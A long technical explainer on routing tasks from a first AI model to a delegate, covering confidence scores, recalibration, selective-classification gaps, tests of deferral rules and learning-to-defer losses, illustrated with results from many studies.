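Asking people which tasks are hard takes much less work than running a pilot, but their answers may not show which tasks are hard for the model. Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test to people online and to ChatGPT 3.5, a model now long out of date. People got 67% right on average and ChatGPT got 82%. Whether ChatGPT solved a problem was uncorrelated with how many people had failed it, and ChatGPT did worse than people on the problems that people found easy.

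The researchers then paid participants to predict who would get a problem right. Participants correctly expected another person's success rate to fall steeply as problems got harder for people. They expected ChatGPT's to fall about half as steeply, but it didn't fall at all. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after seeing it fail an easy problem than after seeing it fail a hard one. Current models may not perform as ChatGPT did. The finding about people's expectations doesn't depend on the model in the same way, and people could be just as unfamiliar with a newer model's weaknesses.

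Delegating on the basis of such expectations can be worse than delegating at random. In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux used one set of problems that was easy for people and one that was hard for them. People scored 78% on the easy set and 23% on the hard set, while ChatGPT scored 66% on both. Suppose the work is split evenly between the two sets, and ChatGPT hands half of it to people. The overall score is 44.5% if it hands over the hard set, about 58% if it hands over problems at random, and 72% if it hands over the easy set.

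Participants had 60 rounds to learn this, choosing a person or ChatGPT for each problem and seeing the result. When the system had a name and typed out its answers in a human-like way, 55% of participants ended up with the best arrangement and 34% gave every problem to ChatGPT. When it was presented as a "black box", 73% ended up with the best arrangement and 15% gave every problem to ChatGPT. A human-like appearance seems to encourage people to assume that the problems they find hard are also hard for the system.

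There is a similar mismatch with images, though the sample is tiny. *On the Perception of Difficulty*, by Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, compared a model's confidence with people's on ten pictures. On two of them, the model had low confidence and people had medium to high confidence. This is good news for delegation to people, because they can be confident where the model is unsure.

Manual labels sometimes track a model's difficulties. *Inference-Time Distillation* (2025) uses AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out everyday tasks through simulated apps. Each task has one of three difficulty ratings, based on the planning and the number of app interactions it needs. A cheaper model reached 95% of a stronger model's accuracy on the lowest level, 82% on the middle one and 61% on the highest. Sending every task at the highest level to the stronger model gave an accuracy of 0.78 at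 71% of the stronger model's cost. An automatic cascade reached 0.66 at 29% of that cost, but because the budgets differ, these results don't show which method chooses better. The ratings worked there because they described what the software had to do and the cheaper model's results fell from level to level. An operator can check any set of ratings the same way, by comparing the first model's and the delegate's pilot results at each level.

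## Choosing a confidence score and testing it

A threshold can separate easy tasks from hard ones only to the extent that the confidence score reflects their difficulty. Operators can choose from six main kinds of score, and those that take less compute are not always worse.

### How each score works

A classifier produces a number called a logit for each class, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The *top class probability* is the largest of these, and finding it requires no extra computation by the model. It also works for language models on multiple-choice questions. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) used the probability of the answer's first token (a word or part of a word).

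Longer answers need a *token-probability measure*. A language model assigns probabilities to all possible next tokens at each step, and multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. Long answers get low products for no good reason, so most measures take an average over tokens instead. Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What I Don't Know*, average the entropy, a measure of how widely the probability spreads over the candidates, and reverse its sign:

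score = (1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) · log pₜ(v)

Here T is the number of tokens and pₜ(v) is the probability of candidate v at position t. The score is zero if the model is certain of every token and negative otherwise. Computing it requires no extra calls, but the provider has to release the probabilities. When Burleigh (2026) compared the options in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, Anthropic's interface did not release them and OpenAI's withheld them for reasoning models. Token measures also don't separate uncertainty about wording from uncertainty about the answer. A model that is equally likely to begin with "Paris" or "It's Paris" appears uncertain, although both responses give the same answer.

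*Agreement among repeated samples* doesn't require probabilities. The system asks the same question N times, and the score is the share of responses that give the most common answer. The N − 1 extra calls can cancel the savings from a cascade. If a call to the first model costs a fifth as much as a call to the delegate, ten samples cost twice as much as sending the task straight to the delegate.

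Exact matching fails when answers are sentences. *Entropy over groups of equivalent answers*, usually called semantic entropy, groups the sampled answers by meaning and then calculates the entropy of the group sizes. Suppose ten samples contain "Paris" five times, "It's Paris" three times and "Lyon" twice. The entropy is 1.03 if these count as three different answers. Merging "Paris" and "It's Paris" leaves groups of eight and two, and the entropy falls to 0.50. The method needs the same N − 1 extra calls to the first model, plus calls to a model that judges which answers are equivalent.

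*Stated confidence* is a number the model writes when asked how likely its answer is to be correct. With Burleigh's prompt, the model writes a brief justification, then the judgement, then a probability from 0 to 100, all in one response. Asking for the probability uses a few more tokens but no extra call.

A *trained predictor of correctness* is a separate model that learns from the first model's past successes and failures. Rabanser and Papernot trained a small network to predict an image classifier's errors from the 512 numbers in the classifier's next-to-last layer. They used images held out of the classifier's training, because a classifier makes unusually few errors on the images it was trained on.

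| Score | Extra calls to the first model | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Top class probability | none | access to class probabilities |
| Token-probability measure | none | access to token probabilities |
| Agreement among N samples | N − 1 | a way to match answers |
| Entropy over groups of N samples | N − 1 | a model that judges equivalence |
| Stated confidence | none | a few more output tokens |
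| Trained predictor | none | answers already marked right or wrong |

An operator who trains the first model can also use a deep ensemble, which averages the probabilities of several separately trained networks. Using five networks takes five times the training and computation. In the doctoral thesis *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, Rabanser (2025) gets a similar signal from copies of one network saved at different points during training, so only one network has to be trained.

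### Why recalibration cannot reorder tasks

Calibration is how closely confidence scores match actual success rates, while ranking is the order in which the scores place tasks. Operators often try to improve a poor score by recalibrating it, which means using tasks with known outcomes to fit a function that converts old scores into more accurate probabilities. If the function never decreases as the old score rises, recalibration cannot reverse the order of any two tasks.

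*Isotonic regression* is a common method of this kind. It works up from the lowest score, and wherever accuracy would fall as confidence rises, it averages the neighbouring answers until it no longer does. Applied to the ten invented answers in the first section's table, it gives the top four answers a new score of 1. Answers 5 to 7 get 0.67, answers 8 and 9 get 0.5, and answer 10 gets 0. (Ten answers are far too few for a real fit.)

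After recalibration, a threshold of 0.8 keeps four answers, all correct, where it used to keep five, one of them wrong. The operator could have kept the same four by setting the old threshold at 0.86. Recalibration offers no better trade-off between coverage and risk, because answer 5, which is wrong, still doesn't rank below the correct answers 6 and 7. It also removes some options, because answers 5 to 7 are now tied and the system must keep all three or none. Rabanser and Papernot advise against histogram binning, which gives every answer in a range the same score, because the choice among tied answers is effectively random. Keeping the old score to break ties avoids this.

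*Temperature scaling*, the most widely used method, is a partial exception. It divides every logit by the same number T before the softmax. This preserves the order of inputs by confidence when there are two classes, but can change it when there are three or more. In Rabanser and Papernot's example, one input has logits of −2, −3 and −3 and a top probability of 0.576. Another has logits of 0, −0.1 and −3 and a top probability of 0.512. At T = 3 the top probabilities become 0.411 and 0.428, so the second input now ranks higher. Such swaps need an unusual pattern among the logits of the lower-ranked classes, and the improvements researchers have measured are small.

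### The gap to a perfect ordering

Rabanser and Papernot compare a real score with a perfect one, which ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. If the first model's accuracy on all tasks is a, the best possible accuracy at coverage c is

1 when c ≤ a, and a/c when c > a.

The *selective classification gap* is this bound minus the system's accuracy at the same coverage. In the table of ten answers, the model is right 70% of the time, so at 70% coverage the bound is 100%. Six of the seven answers the model keeps are right, or 86%, so the gap is 14 points. At 80% coverage the bound is 87.5% and the model's accuracy is 75%, so the gap is 12.5 points.

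Their theorem bounds the gap by the sum of five terms, each with its own remedy:

- *Bayes noise* is error that no model could avoid, because the input doesn't settle the answer. A smudged digit may really be either a 1 or a 7. Repeated labelling shows how much of this there is.
- *Approximation error* comes from a first model too weak to find an answer that the input does settle. A larger model reduces it.
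- *Ranking error* is the accuracy lost by keeping the wrong tasks. It equals the average chance of success on the most promising share c of tasks, minus the average on the tasks that the score actually selects. Better scores reduce it.
- *Statistical noise* comes from testing on a limited sample. Four times as many tasks halve it.
- *Residual slack* covers imperfect training and differences between the training data and the tasks the system meets in use.

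The theorem is more useful as a list of causes than as a budget that adds up. Rabanser and Papernot describe approximation error as the model's shortfall from the best possible predictor. Measured that way, it and Bayes noise already add up to the whole error rate on the kept tasks, which is never smaller than the gap. (Their printed formula for two classes doesn't quite measure that shortfall: it gives zero for a model that always answers "1", however often that is wrong.)

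An exact split of the gap has only two parts, ranking error and the distance between the bound and the accuracy that the best available ordering would achieve. At 70% coverage, ranking error is zero in both of the previous section's workloads, but the gap is 20 points in the even workload, where the model has an 80% chance of success on every task, and 2 points in the mixed one. So a wide gap doesn't prove that the score is poor. The tasks may just be about equally difficult, in which case improving the score won't narrow the gap.

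Rabanser and Papernot tested the causes one by one. On artificial data made of two interlocking crescents of points, the gap widened when they made the crescents overlap more or used a simpler model. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, larger networks came closer to the bound. Temperature scaling improved calibration but barely changed the gap, while ensembles of five networks narrowed it most. The gap grew when they corrupted the test photographs and when they tested a cancer-detection model on tissue slides from a different hospital.

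A smaller test on Google's Gemma 3 language models gave similar results. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, moving from the 4-billion-parameter model to the 12-billion one raised accuracy from 59.6% to 74.5% and cut the average gap from 0.107 to 0.082. For the smaller model, the gap was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. Part of that difference is arithmetic, because a model that is nearly always right has few errors to rank wrongly.

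Their trained predictor can also test any other score. If it predicts errors better than the score does, the score omits useful information. On CIFAR-10 the predictor added little. On CIFAR-100 it improved on the top class probability, with or without temperature scaling, but not on the ensemble. A failure to improve on a score is weaker evidence than an improvement, because a different predictor might have succeeded.

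### Does the score carry information?

Bailo (2026), in *System Switch*, tested several first models with the same delegate in the video game Doom. The first models were small single-pass decision models like those of Allahyar and colleagues. The delegate was Qwen3.6, a much larger language model that reasons before answering and was right 69% of the time. Bailo put 600 questions to them about which command to give next, such as attacking an enemy or opening a door, and took the answers of a rule-based program as correct. These are the results for four of the first models when the least confident 30% of decisions went to the delegate:

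| First model | Accuracy alone | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy with 30% deferred | Gain over random deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, base version | 56% | 0.16 | 0.89 | 75% | +15 points |
| Laya, typed-decisions version | 59% | 0.29 | 0.77 | 67% | +5 points |
| Kev 9B | 60% | 0.28 | 0.61 | 62% | −1 point |
| Strands Decider | 59% | 0.21 | 0.60 | 60% | −2 points |

The four models are almost equally accurate, yet only the two versions of Laya beat random deferral. For Kev 9B and Strands Decider, the 95% intervals include zero, so deferring by confidence was not measurably better than deferring at random. Calibration would have been a poor guide to which models' confidence scores are useful for deferral. Clef-Flash, one of the two best-calibrated models without special training, had a calibration error of 0.10 but an AUROC of only 0.68.

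Bailo picked the base version of Laya after seeing its results, which biases its measured gain upward. To correct for this, Bailo split the games in half 500 times, chose the model and deferral rate on one half, and measured the gain on the other. The gain over random deferral was still 13 points, with an interval from 8 to 18. The gain over the better of the two answerers working alone was 5 points, but this was much less certain, with an interval from −12 to 11. The experiment therefore supports only the claim that deferral can roughly match the delegate's accuracy with a third as many calls to it, and only where time allows. The delegate wrote a median of 1,300 tokens per decision, while the game requires a decision every half second.

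The order of the options mattered too. When Bailo shuffled them, Laya's AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.72 and its gain fell from 15 points to 7. But across nine models and both orders, models with a higher AUROC still tended to gain more (rank correlation 0.87).

#### Stated confidence in three model families

Burleigh, of the online education provider Khan Academy, tested whether stated confidence works for marking. Each of the 2,100 tasks was to judge whether a student's conversation with a chatbot showed understanding of a mathematical idea, and three experts had judged each one. Burleigh paired a small and a large model from each of three companies and measured agreement with the experts' majority using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

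| | Claude Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 nano to GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the small model's confidence | 0.857 | 0.757 | 0.678 |
| Distinct confidence values | 13 | 36 | 3 |
| Deferral rate | 7% | 47% | 13% |
| Kappa, small model alone | 0.783 | 0.677 | 0.740 |
| Kappa, cascade | 0.802 | 0.763 | 0.783 |
| Kappa, large model alone | 0.819 | 0.770 | 0.810 |
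| Cost saving against the large model | 76% | 49% | 81% |

The Gemini cascade showed a statistically detectable loss compared with its large model, but the Claude and GPT cascades did not. Burleigh reasonably concludes that the quality of the confidence signal is the bottleneck. The Claude result is only weak reassurance, though, because the interval for the loss runs up to 0.039, slightly more than the whole difference between Haiku and Opus.

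The Gemini result also looks better when compared with random deferral, which Burleigh doesn't do. The cascade closed about 60% of the difference in kappa between the small and large models by deferring 13% of the judgements, whereas deferring 13% at random would close roughly 13% of it. So the stated confidence was useful for selecting those judgements, but it was at least 99% for all of the other 87%, so it could barely rank them.

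Confidence was lower on judgements where the experts disagreed, and it was also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Haiku's AUROC was 0.876 on unanimous judgements and 0.620 on split ones. Some of that drop probably comes from marking answers against the majority view, since a two-to-one majority can be wrong. The large models also did poorly on the deferred judgements. Opus had a kappa of only 0.471 on those it received, compared with 0.211 for Haiku.

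### Leaving the decision to the model

In both studies, a rule outside the model compares the score with a threshold. Some systems instead let a reasoning model decide, partway through a task, whether to call a tool. Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, tested how such models respond to a confidence signal. They stopped each model just before the end of its reasoning and inserted either "I feel confident in my answer." or "I do not feel confident in my answer." The model then either answered or called the tool. Everything before the inserted sentence was identical, so any systematic difference in tool use came from the sentence.

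Across nine open-weight models and two sets of questions, the median difference in tool calls was 20.6 percentage points. For two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, it was between 53 and 70 points. But a median of 42% of the changes in the models' decisions were well targeted, only 2 points more than random selection would give. A change counted as well targeted if the model called the tool on a question it had failed without help, or answered alone on one it had solved.

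Most of the models didn't use their unaided abilities to filter a misleading signal, but there were exceptions. Qwen3-4B beat random selection by 18.8 points on one set of questions. Even without an inserted sentence, most models called the tool slightly more often on questions they would fail.

The inserted sentences were unrelated to whether the answer was right, so the study doesn't show how models would respond to an accurate score. A model that follows any signal would also follow an accurate one, but the median difference was 20.6 points, so many decisions stay the same whichever sentence the model reads. An operator with a well-tested score gets more predictable results by applying the threshold outside the model.

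### Training the first model to separate its errors

Recalibration leaves the order of tasks alone, but further training of the first model can change it. Rabanser and colleagues developed a training loss called *Gatekeeper* for this purpose. It applies to a model that has already learned its task:

loss = α · L(correct) + (1 − α) · L(incorrect)

For examples the model gets right, L(correct) is the standard cross-entropy loss, which falls as the probability of the true class rises. For examples it gets wrong, L(incorrect) measures how far the model's probabilities are from being equal across all classes. Training therefore raises confidence on correct answers and lowers it on wrong ones. For language models, the same loss is applied to each token.

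The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. Lowering α puts more weight on flattening wrong answers, which separates right answers from wrong ones better but makes the first model less accurate overall. Rabanser and colleagues found this trade-off in image classifiers, in Gemma language models and in models that answer questions about pictures. They also tried telling the language models to be less confident when unsure, or to answer "N", but neither instruction reliably helped.

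The measure of success was the share of the gap between random and ideal deferral that the cascade closes, averaged over all deferral rates. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the reported score improved by a factor of 7 on the easy set and 10 on the hard set. These factors don't show whether the whole system becomes more accurate, because the random and ideal baselines both change with the first model's accuracy.

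Suppose training lowers a first model's accuracy from 80% to 70% but makes its confidence scores rank every wrong answer below every right one, while the delegate is right 95% of the time. At a 30% deferral rate, the system's accuracy is 98.5%, compared with 97.1% for the mixed workload without the training. At a 10% deferral rate, its accuracy is only 79.5%, compared with 85.7%, because most of the new errors are not deferred. An operator who can defer only a few queries should therefore compare total accuracy at the planned rate before adopting a low α.

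### When a higher threshold makes answers worse

Raising the threshold normally makes the kept answers more accurate, but it can also make them less accurate. In the table of ten answers, moving the threshold from 0.70 to 0.85 drops two correct answers, and accuracy on those still kept falls from 86% to 80%. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) gives the exact condition for avoiding this in systems that rank things, such as recommenders and hospital triage queues.

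Accuracy on the answers at or above the threshold never falls as the threshold rises if and only if, for any threshold a and higher threshold b, the answers with confidence between a and b are on average no more accurate than those at b or above. Accuracy above a is a weighted average of accuracy in the band from a to b and accuracy above b, so raising the threshold from a to b lowers accuracy exactly when the band is more accurate than what remains. Doku calls such a band an inversion zone. There are none if a task with higher confidence always has at least as high a chance of being answered correctly. This condition is stricter than the first, and Doku suggests checking it with a rank correlation.

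Passing this check is only a minimum requirement. The even workload passes because its accuracy stays at 80% at every threshold, but its score is useless. The check also doesn't account for how well the delegate performs.

Doku's experiments suggest that the choice of confidence score should depend on why the system is uncertain. A simple count of past observations can be a good score when the system lacks data, for instance about a new user, but it can mislead when circumstances have changed, because it may include many outdated observations.

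Both cases occur in MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. For users new to the system, Doku used the number of ratings each film had as the confidence score. Dropping the least certain 25% of predictions cut the typical error from 1.057 to 1.012 stars. For ratings made later than the training data, dropping the least certain 10% cut the error from 1.027 to 1.021, but dropping 25% raised it to 1.035. Dropping predictions at random kept the error between 1.024 and 1.028, so the rise is probably more than noise. Using disagreement among five separately trained models as the score worked much better on the later ratings, cutting the error from 1.024 to 1.001.

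An inversion can also come from a badly built score. Doku first built a score on data from Criteo, an advertising company, by combining several features with weights set by hand. In the low-confidence group, 9.3% of sessions led to a purchase or other conversion, compared with 6.9% in the middle group. A logistic regression on the same features removed the inversion.

### Testing a score before using it

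The operator needs test tasks that were not used to train the first model or any predictor of correctness, with answers from both the first model and the delegate. The operator chooses the score and the threshold on one part of these tasks and measures the result on another. Related tasks, such as all decisions from one game or all scans from one patient, should go in the same part. If the system will run for months, the later tasks should be used for testing, since a random split would have hidden the failure on later film ratings. The format of the tasks, including the order of any options, should match real use.

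The main result to report is the difference in accuracy between deferring by confidence and deferring the same share of tasks at random. AUROC is a useful supplement, but it doesn't show whether the delegate does any better on the tasks it receives.

That difference needs a confidence interval. The bootstrap is a standard method. It draws a new sample of the same size from the test tasks with replacement, recalculates the difference, repeats this thousands of times and uses the middle 95% of the results as the interval. If tasks are related, it should draw whole groups, as Bailo did with games. Small tests can be badly misleading. In Bailo's 130-question pilot, Strands Decider seemed to have an AUROC of 0.41, worse than chance, and the two versions of Laya came out in the opposite order from the full test. The number of errors matters more than the number of tasks. If the first model is 99%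 accurate, 300 tasks contain about three errors, which is too few to show whether the score ranks errors low.

Finally, the operator should calculate AUROC within each type of task. The base version of Laya had an AUROC of 0.89 over all questions but 0.52 within types, nearly the same as the mixed workload's 0.89 and 0.5. Laya was right on 98% of the questions where the correct command was to attack and on none where it was to leave, and its confidence mostly reflected that difference. The score was still valuable in Doom, where the system can't know the right type of command in advance. But if the type is visible beforehand, as when a firm receives both invoices and contracts, a fixed rule that sends every contract to the delegate may do just as well. Such a score also loses its value if one type comes to dominate the workload.

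Strands Decider had the opposite pattern, with an AUROC of 0.60 overall and 0.77 within types. Its confidence helped to separate right from wrong answers of the same type, but its confidence level varied between types in ways that didn't match their accuracy. When the task type is known, recalibrating each type separately can correct this. Each type then has its own function for converting confidence scores, which can change how tasks of different types rank against each other but keeps the order within each type.

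## Deciding whether the model's confidence is enough or a deferral rule must be learned

A confidence score estimates the first model's chance of being right, but not the delegate's. Often a confidence threshold is still the best possible rule. In other workloads, a threshold sends the delegate the wrong tasks, and a rule fitted to the delegate's past performance does better.

### The optimal rule

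For a given task, let p1 be the probability that the first model's answer is right and p2 the probability that the delegate's would be. An error costs 1, and each deferral costs an extra c, whoever turns out to be right. Then:

expected cost of keeping the task = 1 − p1

expected cost of deferring it = (1 − p2) + c

Deferring is cheaper exactly when

p2 − p1 > c.

Choosing the lower-cost option on every task minimizes total cost. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues prove this for a cascade of two fixed models in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023). Mozannar and Sontag had already proved the version with c = 0 in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020). If the delegate is always right, p2 is 1 and the condition becomes Chow's rule.

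Many operators limit the number of deferrals instead of setting a penalty for each one. Under mild conditions, every such limit corresponds to some value of c, so the best policy is to defer the tasks with the largest p2 − p1. A wrong decision loses the distance between p2 − p1 and c. Suppose c is 0.05 and the model keeps a task that it gets right 70% of the time. The loss is 0.02 if the delegate would be right 77% of the time, and 0.20 if the delegate would be right 95% of the time. A rule can therefore be imprecise when p2 − p1 is close to c without much harm.

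### When confidence gives the same order

A confidence threshold defers the tasks with the lowest p1 first, while the optimal rule defers those with the lowest p1 − p2. Lemma 4.1 of Jitkrittum and colleagues states that if both rules rank every pair of tasks in the same order, the threshold achieves the best possible accuracy at every deferral rate.

The table shows three tasks and three possible delegates. Each cell gives the delegate's chance of being right, followed by its advantage over the first model.

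| First model's chance | Constant delegate | Delegate that declines slowly | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.80 (−0.10) | 0.95 (+0.05) | 0.95 (+0.05) |
| 0.6 | 0.80 (+0.20) | 0.85 (+0.25) | 0.95 (+0.35) |
| 0.3 | 0.80 (+0.50) | 0.70 (+0.40) | 0.30 (0.00) |

With the constant delegate, the advantage grows steadily as the first model's chance falls, because the delegate's accuracy is the same on every task. The slowly declining delegate also satisfies the lemma, because its accuracy falls on the same tasks as the first model's but by less at each step. With the specialist, a threshold would defer the bottom task, where deferral gains nothing, before the middle one.

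The lemma explains why confidence was still the right basis for delegating in the mixed workload when the delegate scored 98% on easy tasks and 88% on hard ones. The delegate's advantage was zero on the easy tasks and 50 points on the hard ones. But the lemma requires tasks with equal p1 to also have equal p2, which real data will seldom satisfy exactly. The lemma also concerns true probabilities, so a confidence score that ranks the first model's errors badly can fail even where the lemma holds.

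### Three ways a threshold can fail

Suppose a firm's model receives 1,000 questions and can defer any of them to a tax specialist. On 600 routine questions, both are right 95% of the time. On 200 tax questions, the model is right 60% of the time and the specialist 95%. On 200 medical questions, the model is right 50% of the time and the specialist 30%. The model alone gets 79% right. A confidence threshold that defers 20% of the questions picks the medical ones, and accuracy falls to 75%. Deferring 20% at random would give 79.6%, and deferring the tax questions would give 86%.

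Jitkrittum and colleagues produced the same failure with photographs. Their first model was a small network trained on all the classes of ImageNet, a standard photograph collection with 119 classes of dog. The delegate was a larger network trained on all the dog images and a varying share of the others. When that share was 100%, the first model's confidence was about as good a guide to deferral as any alternative. When it was only 4% or 2%, deferring by confidence sent the delegate many photographs of things it had barely learned. A rule that compared both networks' confidence did much better by deferring only dogs, but it had to run the delegate on every image, which a cascade is meant to avoid. The researchers then trained a small network to predict the delegate's advantage from the first model's class probabilities alone. This network also learned to defer mainly dogs, and it helped most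 at low deferral rates.

Confidence thresholds can also defer the wrong tasks when labels are noisy. If the training labels for some classes are random, both models can only guess on those classes. With 100 classes, each is right about 1% of the time, so the delegate has no advantage. But the first model is least confident on these tasks, so a threshold defers them first. Jitkrittum and colleagues scrambled the training labels of 10 or 25 classes of CIFAR-100 and paired an 8-layer network with a 14-layer one. Learned rules beat confidence over a wide range of deferral rates because they deferred other images instead of those from the scrambled classes.

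The third failure comes from a difference between the training data and the tasks in use. In another CIFAR-100 experiment, common classes had 500 training images each and rare ones had 50, while the test set had equal numbers of every class. The 56-layer delegate did better on rare classes than the 8-layer first model, and a learned rule used this difference by deferring images from those classes. Without the imbalance, learned rules gained little or nothing.

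### Fitting a rule to two finished models

The learned rules in these experiments leave both models unchanged, so they suit an operator who buys the models or can't afford to retrain them. Jitkrittum and colleagues tried three training targets:

- The *difference in correctness* is +1 if only the delegate is right, −1 if only the first model is right and 0 otherwise. Its average over similar tasks is p2 − p1, the quantity in the optimal rule.
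- The *difference in probability* replaces right and wrong with the probability that each model gave to the true answer. It carries more detail but requires probabilities from the delegate, which a person seldom provides.
- The *delegate's top probability* is compared with the first model's once a network has learned to predict it. Training needs no correct answers, but the rule then relies on both models' probabilities being accurate.

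None of these helps if the delegate's errors can't be predicted from the rule's inputs. The best prediction is then the same for every task, and the rule reduces to a plain threshold. A learned rule can also fail because its training sample is too small. When the dog specialist had trained on 8% of the other images, its advantage was harder to predict, and a rule based on the difference in correctness fitted its training data well but failed on new images, even though the rule's network had only two hidden layers, of 64 and 16 units.

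In *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) make two reweighted copies of the training tasks, one favouring tasks the first model does well on and the other favouring tasks the delegate does well on. Each task's weight is exp(−loss/γ), where the loss is the first model's in one copy and the delegate's in the other, and γ controls how strongly errors count. A small network then learns to tell which copy a task came from, and the rule defers tasks that look more typical of the delegate's copy.

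With a loss of 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, and γ at 0.5, a right answer has a weight of 1 and a wrong one 0.135. Take a kind of task that the first model gets right half the time and the delegate 90% of the time. Its average weight is 0.57 in the first model's copy and 0.91 in the delegate's, so the network should put the probability of the first model's copy at 0.57/(0.57 + 0.91), or 0.38. If both were right 90% of the time, it would be 0.5. The operator defers tasks below a cut-off and can move the cut-off without retraining. (The experiments used smoother losses than this one.)

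Soen and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-100 and on sets of small medical images. On clean data, all the methods performed about equally well. With noisy labels, rare classes or a specialist delegate, the density-ratio method usually came first or second. Confidence did extremely badly with a specialist on DermaMNIST (skin images). The difference in correctness did very well there but failed with a specialist on PathMNIST (tissue images), where one of the two density-ratio variants also lost accuracy. An operator therefore can't choose a rule from the literature alone and has to test several.

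The two models learned from the corrupted data, but the deferral rule was fitted on clean data that matched the test set. The experiments therefore show that a rule can compensate for faults in the models' training, but not how well it works when the tasks change after it is fitted.

### Training the first model and the rule together

An operator who can train the first model can also gain by not making it learn tasks it will never answer. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with invented data that fall into two groups and a first model that can only separate classes with a straight line. No single line works for both groups. If the delegate is perfect on the larger group, the first model should be trained to fit only the smaller one, even though this lowers its own average accuracy. A model trained in the usual way to fit both groups would fit neither.

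*Learning to defer* aims for this division of labour by minimising the error of the whole system. For each training task it needs the input, the true answer and the delegate's answer. The system loss on a task is:

- 1 if the rule keeps the task and the first model is wrong
- 1 if the rule defers the task and the delegate is wrong
- 0 otherwise

Networks learn through small adjustments that each lower the loss a little. A small adjustment usually changes no decision, so this loss stays flat and doesn't indicate which adjustment to make. Other search methods are limited too. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) studied the simplest case, with two classes and straight-line boundaries for both the first model and the deferral rule. They prove that, if a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find a pair that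 does noticeably better than a coin toss, even when a perfect pair exists. They also give an exact integer-programming method that works for moderately sized problems.

#### Deferral as an extra class

The usual solution is a *surrogate loss*, a smooth function that is easier to minimise and leads to the same decisions. Mozannar and Sontag give the network one output for each class and one more for deferral. The softmax function turns these into probabilities q, and the loss on a training task is

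loss = −log q(true class) − [1 if the delegate was right, 0 if not] · log q(defer).

In use, the system takes whichever option has the largest output. To see why this works, consider tasks that look alike to the network. Let η(k) be the share whose true class is k, and let a be the delegate's accuracy on them. The average loss is

−Σ η(k) · log q(k) − a · log q(defer).

A weighted sum of this kind is smallest when each q is proportional to its weight. The weights add up to 1 + a, so a fully trained network gives q(k) = η(k)/(1 + a) and q(defer) = a/(1 + a). Here are the outputs for a task with three classes and two possible delegates:

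| Option | True probability | Output if the delegate is right 80% of the time | Output if the delegate is right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Class 2 | 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Class 3 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Defer | – | 0.44 | 0.33 |

The task goes to the better delegate. All the outputs share the same denominator, so the model defers exactly when a exceeds the largest class probability, which is the optimal rule with c = 0. A surrogate is called *Bayes-consistent* when minimising it over all possible functions gives the optimal decisions, and Mozannar and Sontag prove that their surrogate has this property.

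They mainly compared joint training with a method used by Raghu and colleagues, which trains one model to do the task and another to predict whether the delegate will be right, then chooses the model or the delegate, whichever has the higher predicted probability of being right. In 200 artificial problems with two groups in the data, joint training was 6.4 points more accurate on average, but only with a setting that ignored the tasks the delegate got right. Without that setting, it only matched the comparison method. On CIFAR-10, with a simulated delegate that was perfect on some classes and guessed on the rest, joint training's average advantage was about 1 point. With only 2,000 training images and a delegate perfect on five classes, joint training reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for the other method, because it used the data better by training one network instead of two.

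Results with more realistic delegates were less clear. In one test, Mozannar and Sontag used people's labels of CIFAR-10 images to simulate a person who was right about 95% of the time. Joint training reached 96.3% accuracy and the comparison method 95.1%, but joint training deferred 48% of the images and the comparison method only 21%, so part of the gain may have come from using the person more. On a hate-speech task with simulated reviewers, the two methods performed about equally well.

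#### Estimating the delegate's accuracy

An operator may also want to know how likely the delegate is to be right, for example to add a fee later. In theory, q(defer)/(1 − q(defer)) gives that probability, so an output of 0.44 means about 0.8. But the softmax doesn't keep a real network's deferral output below one half, and an output of 0.6 would imply an accuracy of 150%.

Verma and Nalisnick (2022) found that the estimates were poorly calibrated in practice and proposed a *one-versus-all* loss instead. *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, by Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, gives the formula. Each output is trained on a separate yes-or-no question, such as "is this class 1?" or "will the delegate be right?", with its own logistic loss. After ideal training, the outputs for the example above are 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.8. The decision is the same, and the last number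 is the delegate's accuracy. However, the class probabilities can be less accurate when there are many classes.

#### Guarantees for limited models

Bayes consistency applies to minimisation over all possible functions. Real networks can represent only some of these functions, and Mozannar and colleagues show that both losses can then miss a perfect solution. They call for *realizable consistency*, which means that if the available models include a pair with no system error, minimising the surrogate finds such a pair.

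The Mozannar–Sontag loss fails this test because it penalises the first model for getting a task wrong even when the system defers it to a delegate who is right. Suppose the delegate is right and the network puts 0.9 on deferral and 0.1 on the true class. The loss is 2.41, and it would fall to 1.39 if the network put 0.5 on each. Training therefore spends some of the first model's limited capacity on tasks it will never answer. Mozannar and colleagues propose

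loss = −2 · log( q(true class) + [1 if the delegate was right, 0 if not] · q(defer) ).

Both of those outputs now have a loss of zero, so the network can leave the task to the delegate without penalty. On artificial data with a perfect solution, training with this loss gave 97.9% accuracy, compared with 89.1% for the Mozannar–Sontag loss and 91.8% for one-versus-all.

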